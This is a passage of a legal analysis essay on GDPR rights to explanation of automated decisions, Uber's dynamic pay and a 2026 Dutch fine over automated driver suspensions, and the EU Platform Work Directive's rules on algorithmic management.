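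Companies fear that the ruling could cover almost any score. CIPL (2024), a think tank with corporate members, warned that applying it too broadly would lead to inconsistent outcomes. Martinović, who studied the ruling's implications for labour law, notes that critics accuse it of creating "systemic fissures" in the GDPR. But a narrow reading may leave workers without an explanation of their scores.

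German courts have since put much of the burden of proof on the person scored. In OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), a Munich appeal court considered a claim to stop a credit agency from scoring someone. According to the headnotes, the claimant had to show specifically that another party's decision in their own case rested solely, or at least decisively, on the score. The headnote in Gesetze Bayern's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025), which concerns a similar claim, requires that the decision rest decisively *and* exclusively on the score. This second test seems stricter than the one in SCHUFA, since a bank can draw strongly on a score and still consider other things.

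These claimants wanted to stop scoring in general, which may be why the courts insisted on a concrete decision. But the same rule would make a worker's claim difficult, because only the employer knows how it used a vendor's rating. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had addressed this problem by requiring Uber, which held the records, to answer the drivers' plausible account in detail. SCHUFA does not settle who must prove how strongly a company relied on a score.

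### An explanation for a refused phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer identified as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had checked her creditworthiness automatically, and the phone company considered the result insufficient. Yet her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, 2025), so knowing the score did not help her understand the refusal.

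An Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to justify sufficiently why it could not. The Vienna Administrative Court, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, then had to decide what the company should disclose. It thought CK was entitled to at least the data behind the factors, the mathematical formula and the values the company had assigned, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law.

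On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a summary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, adds that a full description of every step is not enough either, and that the explanation must fit the individual case and let the person check whether the data are accurate and the company used them lawfully.

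A hypothetical platform closes any account with a risk score of 60 or more, calculated as 3*c* + 25*p* + 5*a*. A driver who receives only this formula can't tell what the letters stand for or what the platform has recorded. A useful explanation would define *c* as the number of rides cancelled that week, *p* as 1 if the driver has changed phones, and *a* as 1 if the account is less than six months old. It would also list what the platform recorded: 12 cancellations, a new phone and a new account, for a total of 66.

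The CJEU also suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For this driver, such an explanation might look like this:

| Data | Score | Account |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 66 | Closed |
| 9 cancellations instead of 12 | 57 | Open |
| No change of phone | 41 | Open |
| Account older than six months | 61 | Closed |

The driver now knows that arguing about the age of the account is pointless. It would be better to show that the new phone replaced a stolen one, or that the app crashed during three of the cancelled rides.

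The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had set a similar standard two years earlier, but it asked for the factors and their weights "on an aggregate level", while the CJEU focused on how a company had used one person's data. A platform that tells every driver only that cancellations count for about half the score would have difficulty meeting the CJEU's standard. But a list of factors and weights gives companies less room to be vague than "procedure and principles" does. The 2025 ruling does not prevent Dutch courts from continuing to require such a list.

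Explaining how different data would have changed a decision can conflict with fraud prevention. If Uber told a driver that nine cancellations would have been acceptable but twelve were not, it would come close to revealing the kind of limit that an Amsterdam judge let it keep secret in 2023. The CJEU said only that this kind of explanation could be appropriate, so Uber could still argue for a less precise one.

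### Who decides what stays secret

Dun & Bradstreet did not have to give CK everything she asked for. The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow national laws that generally deny access when it would endanger a trade secret. The law firm blog datenschutz notizen identifies Section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act as such a law.

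In Hiessl's reading, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had set a fixed minimum that companies had to disclose. The CJEU instead prescribed a procedure, which gives judges more information but makes the result less predictable. A judge who has seen the full formula could order more disclosure than the Amsterdam minimum, or conclude that in a particular case even the weights should stay secret.

The procedure's main advantage is that a company can no longer decide alone what to keep secret. A platform that wants to protect its pricing formula now has to show it to someone independent, whereas the Dutch state withheld SyRI's risk model even from the judges. It is less clear whether the procedure applies when a company keeps something secret to prevent fraud, since a cancellation limit may have little commercial value to a competitor.

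Workers may still be at a disadvantage, because they cannot point out mistakes in material that only the judge has seen. In the invented example, a judge might find nothing odd about 25 points for a new phone, while a driver would know that the platform had told everyone to upgrade. Asking the regulator for its file may not help. In a non-binding opinion in April 2026, Rimvydas Norkus, an adviser to the CJEU, concluded that regulators must respect the right of access when they handle complaints, but that this right covers personal data and not whole case files, according to MLex's *EU data watchdogs must grant GDPR access rights in complaint cases* (2026).

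### A "pyrrhic victory"

Metikoš, who had criticised the Amsterdam court's narrow reading of the right to an explanation, thinks the 2025 judgment both strengthens and weakens people's ability to challenge AI systems, and calls it a "pyrrhic victory" (*Dun & Bradstreet*, 2025). He is mainly concerned that companies write the explanations themselves and have an interest in avoiding blame. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) warns that companies may offer information that calms people down without helping them contest anything. The platform in the example could truthfully tell the driver that nine cancellations would have kept the account open, and never mention the phone. The driver might then accept the decision without learning about the easiest point to contest.

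Complex models make this worse, because several contradictory explanations can seem to fit the same model, which computer scientists call the Rashomon effect. Metikoš objects that the CJEU excluded technical information, such as the formula, that independent experts would need to find out which explanation is right. He favours simpler models for important decisions, because people can inspect directly how they work. He also expects companies to use the trade secrets procedure to cause delay, since regulators and courts are already overloaded. CK's case supports him on delay, because she already had a final decision in her favour before the dispute reached Luxembourg.

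Others read the judgment more favourably. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the CJEU arguably confirmed the right to an explanation of automated decisions, an unexpected resolution of the scholars' debate. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, also concludes that people can now demand an explanation of a specific automated decision. A clear account of what went wrong is more useful than a formula to a driver without a lawyer or data scientist.

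Metikoš writes that the GDPR does not grant "a right to an accurate explanation". This seems too strong as a statement of law, because a company that must explain the principles it "actually applied" breaches that duty if its explanation is false. But he is right that a driver would find it hard to prove that the explanation was false. The CJEU held that a formula is not a sufficient explanation. It did not clearly rule out asking for the formula as well, but companies will cite the judgment when they refuse. Mike (2026) argues similarly, from the technical side, that the GDPR makes explainable AI necessary, but that it is not enough without genuine human oversight and a real opportunity to challenge the result. Metikoš hopes that courts will read the AI Act's separate right to an explanation more generously.

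The judgment also does not address his earlier criticism of the Amsterdam court. CK's case concerned an automated decision under Article 22, so the CJEU did not have to decide whether people can demand an explanation when software only assisted a human. SCHUFA helps such people only if the human relied strongly on a score.

### Later cases and a pending question about necessity

None of the CJEU's Article 22 cases appears to have come from a workplace. The court's *Brillen Rottler* judgment of 19 March 2026 addresses abusive access requests and compensation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of European Union issued judgment clarifying abusive data access*. That topic matters for platforms because Ola accused its drivers of abusing data protection law to prepare another lawsuit.

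A pending case about online shopping could affect workers more. An Austrian consumer association sued Universal Versand, a mail-order company whose software decides whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments. According to the request that the Austrian Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) sent to the CJEU, *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025), the software refuses new customers who are unknown to a credit agency. It rates the others red (refused), green (accepted) or yellow (reviewed by an employee). Customers it refuses can still pay by credit card or PayPal.

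The Austrian court asked whether such a refusal is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. It is inclined to think not, as long as customers have other reasonable ways to pay. A platform might make the same argument about a driver who no longer receives airport rides but can still accept others. But the driver may earn less as a result, while the customer still gets the same goods.

The Austrian court also asked whether the exception for decisions necessary for a contract requires only the decision to be necessary, or also its automation. No court had examined this exception in detail for algorithmic management. The Austrian court favours the second, stricter reading, under which it matters whether people could do the work with reasonable effort. The lower courts had accepted that people could not, because Universal Versand receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month and customers expect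 an immediate answer.

The company could perhaps afford to have employees check every order paid by invoice or in instalments. About 90% of customers pay this way, which means at least 45,000 orders a month. At two minutes per check, the work would take 1,500 hours a month, or about ten full-time employees. The average order is €650, and the company's orders total at least €32.5 million a month. Providing immediate answers late at night would be harder.

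The CJEU does not appear to have ruled by December 2026. If it accepts speed as a reason for automation, Uber and Ola will have a stronger argument for automatic matching, though hardly for deductions. The Austrian court has also asked who must prove which data a company used and whether those data can predict what the company claims they predict. Universal Versand's privacy notice, for instance, states that customers with a paid email service are less likely to default than those with a free one. A driver with a bad fraud score would benefit considerably if the company had to prove that each such factor was relevant.

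## Use of the disclosed data, and the 2026 fine and group claim against Uber

The Amsterdam judgments on access and explanation gave some drivers information, but none required Uber to pay drivers more or to change how it calculates their pay. Researchers have since used drivers' data to study Uber's pay, and a foundation has used similar data to estimate damages in a claim covering seven countries. Separately, a complaint from French drivers led to the August 2026 fine.

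### What drivers' data showed about Uber's pay

Uber used to charge British passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed percentage of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and it appears to have extended this across the UK by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the route, the time, the likelihood that someone will cancel, and other factors it has not disclosed. Its share therefore varies from trip to trip. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and forbade drivers to ask.

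But many of the passenger fares were still in the files that Uber sent to drivers who requested their data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study, used the files of 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit that had supported the Amsterdam lawsuits, requested the data for the drivers. A typical response contained 40 to 45 files with no common trip number, so the researchers had to match trips to payments by their timestamps. They also met 15 drivers to discuss what to measure.

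The drivers' hourly pay depends heavily on what counts as work. Uber counts only the time from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger. The employment tribunal in *Uber v Aslam* also counted time drivers spent logged in and available. From 2020 to 2024 the drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and vehicle costs.

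The table compares the main results before and after dynamic pricing. The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and cover one year on each side of the change. The last row compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour by Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
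| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Uber's mean share did not change, which supports the company's statement that its cut has stayed stable. But Uber now takes a higher percentage of expensive fares. Suppose it takes 40% of a £50 fare and 10% of a £10 fare. The average of the two rates is 25%, but Uber keeps £21 of the £60 that passengers paid, or 35%. On some trips in the study Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger paid.

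The rise in what Uber kept per hour is harder to attribute to dynamic pricing, because the earlier period includes the pandemic and a year in which Uber's commission was still 20%.

The researchers also followed 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before the change and the year after it. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 of them were worse off. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger drop than in the full sample, although this drop is £1.45 and the table shows £3.14 for the full sample. They may have adjusted only the full-sample figures for inflation. The drivers who gained had accepted slightly more of the rides they were offered, but the researchers found no clear difference in experience or hours worked.

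Drivers had complained that they could no longer predict what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and used them to predict pay in another year. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 for 2023. The researchers connect this drop to dynamic pricing.

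Their own results make that explanation less certain, because a model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023. The 2022 data may be part of the problem, since a fare field in Uber's files changed meaning that February. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new patterns. The evidence on pay is therefore stronger than the evidence on predictability.

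The sample is also small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more trouble with Uber than others. The researchers acknowledge both points and add that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers could have lowered pay at the same time.

An Uber spokesperson said the company did not "recognise the figures", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). Uber said that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that they received a weekly breakdown of what they and the company had earned from trips. The earnings total doesn't answer the study, because it can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours.

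The weekly breakdown is relevant, but Uber introduced it only around the end of 2024 and calculates its share differently from the researchers. Suppose the full price of a trip is £20, the passenger gets a £2 discount, and the driver receives £14. The researchers would put Uber's share at £6, or 30%. Uber deducts the discount from its own share, which leaves £4, or 20% of the full price. Both figures are defensible, but a driver who sees only a weekly average cannot tell how Uber divided any particular fare.

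### How a French complaint led to the fine

Brahim Ben Ali, a driver from the outskirts of Lille, began asking Uber for his data because he could not understand why others earned more. He worked for Uber from 2015 to 2019 and says he sometimes drove 60 to 70 hours a week for less than €6 an hour. According to Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, he says Uber refused his requests or answered them only in part. After he helped organise protests in 2019, he lost access to the app without explanation. He turned to the French regulator, the CNIL, and then to PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers obtain their data.

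In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a collective complaint with the CNIL on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority investigated it as Uber's lead regulator. According to the CNIL, the complaint had already led to two fines, €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. Uber is contesting both.

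The third decision, dated 17 August 2026, fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, without human involvement. The suspected fraud included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The software had also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority concluded that these decisions breached Article 22 of the GDPR.

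According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the authority also found that Uber had told drivers less about the automated decisions than Article 13 requires. Uber had ended the violations by the time of the decision.

### What the fine adds to the court rulings

The regulator's findings on fraud concern different decisions from those in the 2023 deactivation case. That case dealt with permanent deactivations for fraud, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held only that Uber had failed to show that its staff's reviews were much more than symbolic. The regulator conducted its own investigation and concluded that nobody had been involved at all, but its findings on fraud cover temporary blocks. Uber maintains that it never closed an account permanently for fraud without human review,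 and the fine does not contradict this.

The decision also extends Article 22 to short interruptions of work. Like the Court of Appeal, the regulator considered temporary blocks significant, because a blocked driver cannot earn through the app.

The Court of Appeal had ordered only explanations, while the regulator fined Uber for the automated decisions. The regulator could also examine how Uber had treated drivers who never made a request, and it did not need each driver to prove a personal loss.

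The size of the €825 million fine makes the prohibition harder to ignore. Penalty payments at €4,000 a day, the rate Uber incurred in 2023 for disobeying the Court of Appeal, would take about 565 years to reach the same total. The fine is roughly 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion, and the legal maximum is 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The money goes to the state, however, and not to the drivers who lost income.

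### What Uber's appeal must settle

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled on the fine. The sharpest factual dispute is about drivers with low ratings. The regulator found that software had sometimes closed their accounts permanently, while Uber told Reuters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Records of who closed each account, and when, should help resolve this.

The parties disagree more about the effects of temporary blocks. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. A ten-minute block on a quiet Tuesday may cost a driver nothing, but one from Friday evening to Monday morning could cost most of a week's income. A court could accept that temporary blocks can be significant and still require evidence of how long they lasted.

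Uber also said its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a person should have looked at the decisions first. Her reading fits the structure of Article 22 better, because the right to contest is a safeguard for automated decisions that an exception already permits. A driver who gets an account back after a review has still lost work because of a decision made by software alone.

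The appeal could therefore lead a court to examine the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. Uber could argue that it must stop a suspected fraudster before an employee has time to read the file. This argument is more convincing for a driver who appears to be accepting and abandoning one trip after another than for one whose average rating has slowly declined, because a slow decline leaves time for an employee to review the case.

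Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one type of deactivation in one of the years at issue and seems to leave out temporary blocks, so dividing the fine by it, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, is misleading. The obvious way for the authority to answer Uber would be to publish its own count of the drivers affected, but it has not done so.

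The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, although the conduct ended in 2022. The usual method ties the maximum to turnover in the year before the decision, so Uber's growth since 2022 made the fine larger. A reduction would not be unusual. The French courts more than halved Amazon's fine for its warehouse monitoring, and PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. If the court reduces the amount but upholds the findings, other platforms will still have to take the ruling on temporary blocks seriously.

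PersonalData.IO is preparing a lawsuit to seek compensation for drivers, its founder Paul-Olivier Dehaye told Reuters. Worker Info Exchange's sister foundation has already filed one, which concerns pay rather than deactivation.

### The group claim over pay

The foundation, Worker Info Exchange International, sued Uber at the Amsterdam District Court in September 2026. It had sent Uber a formal warning in November 2025 demanding an end to dynamic pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's notice *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). The claim covers every driver who has completed at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. The foundation's website also invites drivers from the rest of the European Economic Area to register, but the summons covers only these seven countries.

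WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an official extract of the summons, sets out the legal theory. Uber's software assigns trips to drivers and sets the pay for each one without human involvement. The foundation argues that these are automated decisions with significant effects, and that no exception in Article 22 permits them. It also argues that Uber had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' personal data and did not tell drivers enough about this use. A separate part of the claim concerns transfers of drivers' data to the United States between August 2021 and November 2023, much the same conduct that led to the €290 million fine.

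The Court of Appeal had already accepted in 2023 that matching and pricing fall under Article 22, but the drivers in that case asked only for information. The foundation now wants the court to order Uber to stop. If Uber loses on Article 22, it will need one of the exceptions to keep operating its system, so it now has to argue them. The EU Court of Justice has to interpret the contract exception in an Austrian case about online shopping, and its ruling could matter a great deal to the claim against Uber.

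Uber management's description of the system supports part of the theory. In a call with investors in February 2024, the chief executive said the company was matching trips to drivers based on their preferences and behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This suggests that pay and offers depend partly on what Uber knows about each driver, though it does not show how much.

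The foundation also asks the court to order Uber to destroy the drivers' personal data it has used for these models. This might have less effect than it appears to, because a trained model can usually keep working after its owner deletes the training data. The order to stop automated pay-setting and allocation would affect drivers more directly.

### How much drivers lost, and why

The foundation commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate lost income, using trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300* (Richardson, 2026) reports the hourly losses, and the summons gives the share of drivers affected.

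| | UK | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the data who lost income | 66.7% | 48% |
| Their average loss per year | £5,337 | €7,508 |
| Their average loss per hour, in real terms | £3.44 | €7.15 |

These averages leave out drivers who did not lose income. In the Dutch data, slightly more than half of the drivers earned as much as before or more. If their income had stayed the same, the average loss across the whole Dutch group would be about €3,600 a year instead of €7,508, and if some of them gained, it would be smaller still. Multiplying the headline figure by the number of drivers in the group therefore would not give the total damage. Some drivers' gains would not defeat the claim, because they do not compensate the drivers who lost money.

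Causation will probably be harder to prove than loss. Under the GDPR, claimants must show that the breach caused their damage, so the court has to consider what drivers would have earned if Uber had obeyed the law. The foundation compares dynamic pay with the earlier system based on time and distance. Uber could reply that it might lawfully have cut the old tariff, in which case drivers would have lost the same money without any automated decision about them personally. The foundation's best answer is that Uber did not cut the tariff openly, and perhaps could not have done so without losing drivers. The Oxford study helps only partly, because it does not claim to have isolated the effect of dynamic pricing.

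The summons includes claims meant to depend less on lost wages. It claims non-material damages for what it describes as permanent surveillance at work and for uncertainty about income. It also claims the amount by which Uber unjustly enriched itself or, alternatively, the profit Uber made from using the data unlawfully. That would shift attention from each driver's earnings to Uber's accounts, although someone would still have to work out how much of the profit came from the unlawful use.

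Uber may defend its pay system much as it responded to the Oxford study, by stressing that drivers can choose their hours and see what a trip pays before accepting it.

The case is at an early stage, and no ruling on admissibility appears to have been published by December 2026. In a Dutch collective action, other organisations normally have three months to file competing claims about the same events, and the court then decides whether the claim is admissible before considering the merits. PersonalData.IO's planned lawsuit could become relevant at that point if it overlaps with this one. Drivers who live in the Netherlands are generally included unless they opt out, while those abroad usually have to opt in.

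Drivers do not have the money for a group claim of this size, so Innsworth Capital, a litigation funder, is paying for the case, and drivers owe nothing if it fails. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the funder can receive up to 25% of drivers' compensation if they win, or 22.5% for union members, although the foundation will ask the court to make Uber pay this fee. The fee on an award of £5,337 could reach £1,334, and the funder would also recover its costs.

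### Information and bargaining power

*Data Laws at Work*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, argues more broadly that using data rights in this way can leave workers' pay and their lack of power unchanged. Metikoš similarly warns that explanations can act as a "procedural sedative". Both criticisms fit much of what has happened at Uber.

In April 2023 the Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain its upfront pricing to the drivers who had sued more than two years earlier. By then, Uber was already replacing that system in the UK with dynamic pricing, so an explanation of how the old software set fares would have told drivers little about their next payment. A company can change its pricing in weeks, far less time than the drivers waited for a judgment.

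The weekly average that Uber now shows drivers could falsely reassure them even if it is accurate. A driver who sees that Uber kept 25% this week may conclude that nothing has changed, and never learn that the company took 45% of the most expensive trip. Full information would not necessarily help either. One driver who challenged Uber over a fare told the Oxford researchers that the reply was, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". The driver knew what the trip would pay but could not negotiate.

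Pay has risen more visibly where authorities could pressure a company directly. In Milan, pressure from prosecutors led Deliveroo to promise a minimum hourly rate and Glovo to offer a higher one. Neither concession depended on an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR.

But the criticism applies better to explanations than to data access. Uber had removed passengers' fares from drivers' reports, and access requests yielded enough of them to show how Uber's share varied. Oxera used the same kind of data to estimate losses for the group claim. A single driver could hardly have done this, because one person's records don't show whether pay fell for everyone or only for that driver.

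Pooling the data took years of work. Binns and colleagues write that their study would have been impossible without Worker Info Exchange's effort to organise drivers, and that getting an answer from a platform often requires lawyers or a complaint to a regulator. They therefore also recommend other sources of information, such as collective agreements and disclosure laws. One such law, in Colorado, requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it.

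The fine partly supports the critics. Uber stopped the automated blocks that the regulator objected to, so data protection law can change how a company treats drivers. But the regulator was enforcing a prohibition, which does not depend on a driver understanding an algorithm and persuading the company to change it. The result also came six years after the complaint, and Ben Ali had stopped driving for Uber before the case began.

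The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, would go further and ban dynamic pay altogether to protect workers from opaque algorithms, according to *Trades Union Congress report calls for ban on "dynamic pricing"* (Partington, 2026). Worker Info Exchange also wants a ban, along with pay for all working time. A return to a fixed commission would give drivers a share of any increase in passengers' fares, as they had before 2023. But Uber could still lower fares or add drivers, which would leave drivers waiting for more of the day, so paid waiting time could matter at least as much to their income as a ban.

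## Which parts of the rulings legislation has adopted or narrowed

Drivers in the Amsterdam cases had to sue to learn how Uber's software assessed them. The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, requires platforms to provide much of that information without a lawsuit, but only once member states have written its rules into national law. They had until 2 December 2026 to do so, and most missed the deadline.

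The EU directive requires courts to presume that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls their work. The platform can challenge this presumption, but it carries the burden of proof. Uber could still point to drivers' investment in their cars, as it did successfully in Amsterdam in January 2026. Most of the directive's rules on algorithmic management also protect self-employed people, so a driver who is found to be self-employed keeps those protections.

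### Software that only advises

The directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people who work through a platform. A company therefore can't avoid its duties to disclose and explain by showing that an employee made the final choice. Italy's Article 1-bis covered similar systems until parliament narrowed it in 2023. Under the directive, driver 3 in the Uber deactivation case would have kept the right to an explanation despite the interview.

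The directive keeps the significance threshold but lists examples of decisions that meet it, including those on access to assignments and "the pricing of individual assignments". This supports the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's view of matching and pricing over the District Court's. The duties also apply when an outside company runs the software, so platform workers avoid some of the difficulty with vendors' scores that remained after *SCHUFA*.

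### What platforms must disclose, and when

Platforms must disclose the main parameters their systems use, the relative importance of each, and how a person's data or behaviour influences the decisions. These disclosures are close to the factors and weights that the Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola to reveal, but differ mainly in who receives the information and when.

| Recipient | When | Level of detail |
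|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Before recruitment or selection starts | Concise, on the systems used in that procedure |
| People working through the platform | By the first working day, before changes that affect their work, and on request | Concise, or detailed on request |
| Workers' representatives | Before the platform uses a system, before such changes, and on request | Detailed |
| National authorities | On request | Detailed |

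The platform must also disclose its grounds for restricting or closing accounts and for refusing payment. The Amsterdam courts granted this information only to drivers whom Uber had deactivated, but under the directive every driver would receive it by their first working day.

The directive does not specify how precise these grounds must be. "Too many cancellation fees" is a ground, but a driver would also want to know the exact limit. The article on disclosure has no exception for trade secrets or fraud prevention, but a platform could argue that an exact limit is not a "main parameter". If the dispute reaches court, the court can order the platform to produce confidential evidence and can take steps to protect it.

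Advance notice would also have helped drivers when Uber introduced dynamic pricing. A platform that planned to include a driver's past acceptance of low fares in its pay formula would have to inform drivers before making the change, and they could then decide whether to keep accepting those fares. But they could not veto the change, and the directive does not regulate how much platforms pay.

Drivers also gain a broader right to data portability that covers data generated through their work, including ratings and reviews. Platforms must provide free tools for this and, on request, send the data directly to a third party, such as a union or a rival platform. Passengers' privacy still limits which data can be shared.

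### Kinds of data platforms may not use

Article 7 prohibits certain uses of data by automated systems, even with the person's consent. Platforms may not process data about a person's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. They also may not predict whether someone will strike, or infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, health or union membership.

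The ban on collecting data outside work would cover one of the Italian regulator's complaints about Foodinho, which had tracked riders after hours. Another provision forbids identifying someone by comparing their biometric data with other people's in a database. Uber's selfie check probably remains lawful if the software compares the driver's face only with their own photo.

These bans would not have stopped Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna, which penalised strikers without predicting or inferring anything about them. They also make one remedy harder, because a platform that wants to excuse strikers may not infer who took part from a cluster of missed shifts. It could perhaps let riders report why they missed a shift, since the directive bans inferring union membership but not recording it. The GDPR's rules on sensitive data would still apply.

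Another provision, more useful against such rankings, requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years how individual decisions affect people's working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives must take part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, and may have to change the system or stop using it. No union would need to sue first, but the platform would largely be assessing its own software.

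### A person must decide to suspend an account

Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other equally harmful decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions, even for urgent cases of suspected fraud. The temporary blocks that led to Uber's 2026 fine would therefore be unlawful however long they lasted.

Following this rule need not be very expensive. Foodinho blocked 53,861 accounts in Italy in 2022. At ten minutes each, those decisions would have taken about 9,000 hours, roughly a year's work for five or six full-time employees. Finding someone to decide at midnight on a Saturday could be harder than handling the total workload.

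The directive is less clear about what counts as restricting an account. Its preamble includes limits on access to assignments, so Ola could not let software quietly stop sending rides to a driver under suspicion. A later booking time for a low-scoring rider also limits access to work. If that counts as a restriction, a manager would have to decide every rider's booking time each week. A court may hesitate to read the directive that broadly, because it groups restrictions with suspension and termination, which are usually more serious.

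The directive also doesn't define when a human has made a decision. An employee who approves 60 suspensions an hour has formally decided each one. The directive requires staff who oversee automated systems to have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and it protects them from dismissal for doing so. It does not expressly apply these requirements to the person who suspends an account. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's demand for evidence that Uber's reviewers had influenced the result therefore remains a useful test of whether a human made the decision.

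The Dutch data protection authority, Uber's lead regulator, consulted on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention in March 2025. The draft covers the reviewer's abilities, the design of the software and the organisation of the work. These are connected, since a reviewer with full authority may still follow the software if the screen shows only its recommendation and there are 50 more files to read. In April 2026 the authority issued guidance on explaining automated decisions. Neither document binds a court, but both matter in practice because data protection authorities will also enforce the directive's main rules on algorithmic management and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit.

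### Written reasons and a reply within two weeks

When Uber closed the accounts of drivers 1, 2 and 4, it did not tell them what they had supposedly done. The directive requires a platform to give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect. The same applies when a platform refuses to pay for completed work, as Ola did through its software. Drivers can discuss the facts with a contact person and request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

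The deadline for correcting an unlawful decision can pass before the platform has to reply to a request for review. The platform has two weeks to reply from the day it receives the request, but two weeks to correct the decision from the day it made it. If a platform closes an account on 1 March and the driver requests a review on 12 March, the reply is due by 26 March, but any correction was due by 15 March. National legislators or courts will have to resolve this.

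Under the preamble, the right to an explanation also covers "a set of decisions" and the lack of a decision. A driver could therefore ask why offers had been poor for three months, which is more useful than asking about a single ride. The article mentions only "any decision", so a platform may dispute this reading.

Some self-employed people cannot use these rights to an explanation and review because the directive excludes "business users", meaning traders who reach consumers through an online intermediary. They are excluded because a 2019 EU regulation protects them separately. Uber's drivers probably fall outside this exclusion, since the EU Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service and not just intermediation. A self-employed cleaner who finds customers through a listing site could have more difficulty avoiding it. The Commission has proposed to repeal the 2019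 regulation, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) covers together with the GDPR. Business users would still benefit from the directive's rules on disclosure and human decisions.

### Rights for representatives

Because the GDPR gives access rights to individuals rather than groups, drivers had to pool their individual requests. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives detailed information about every relevant system, even if no worker has complained. Representatives can also request reviews of decisions on behalf of individual workers and take part in legal proceedings. Platforms must provide a channel through which workers can contact one another and their representatives, and may not monitor it.

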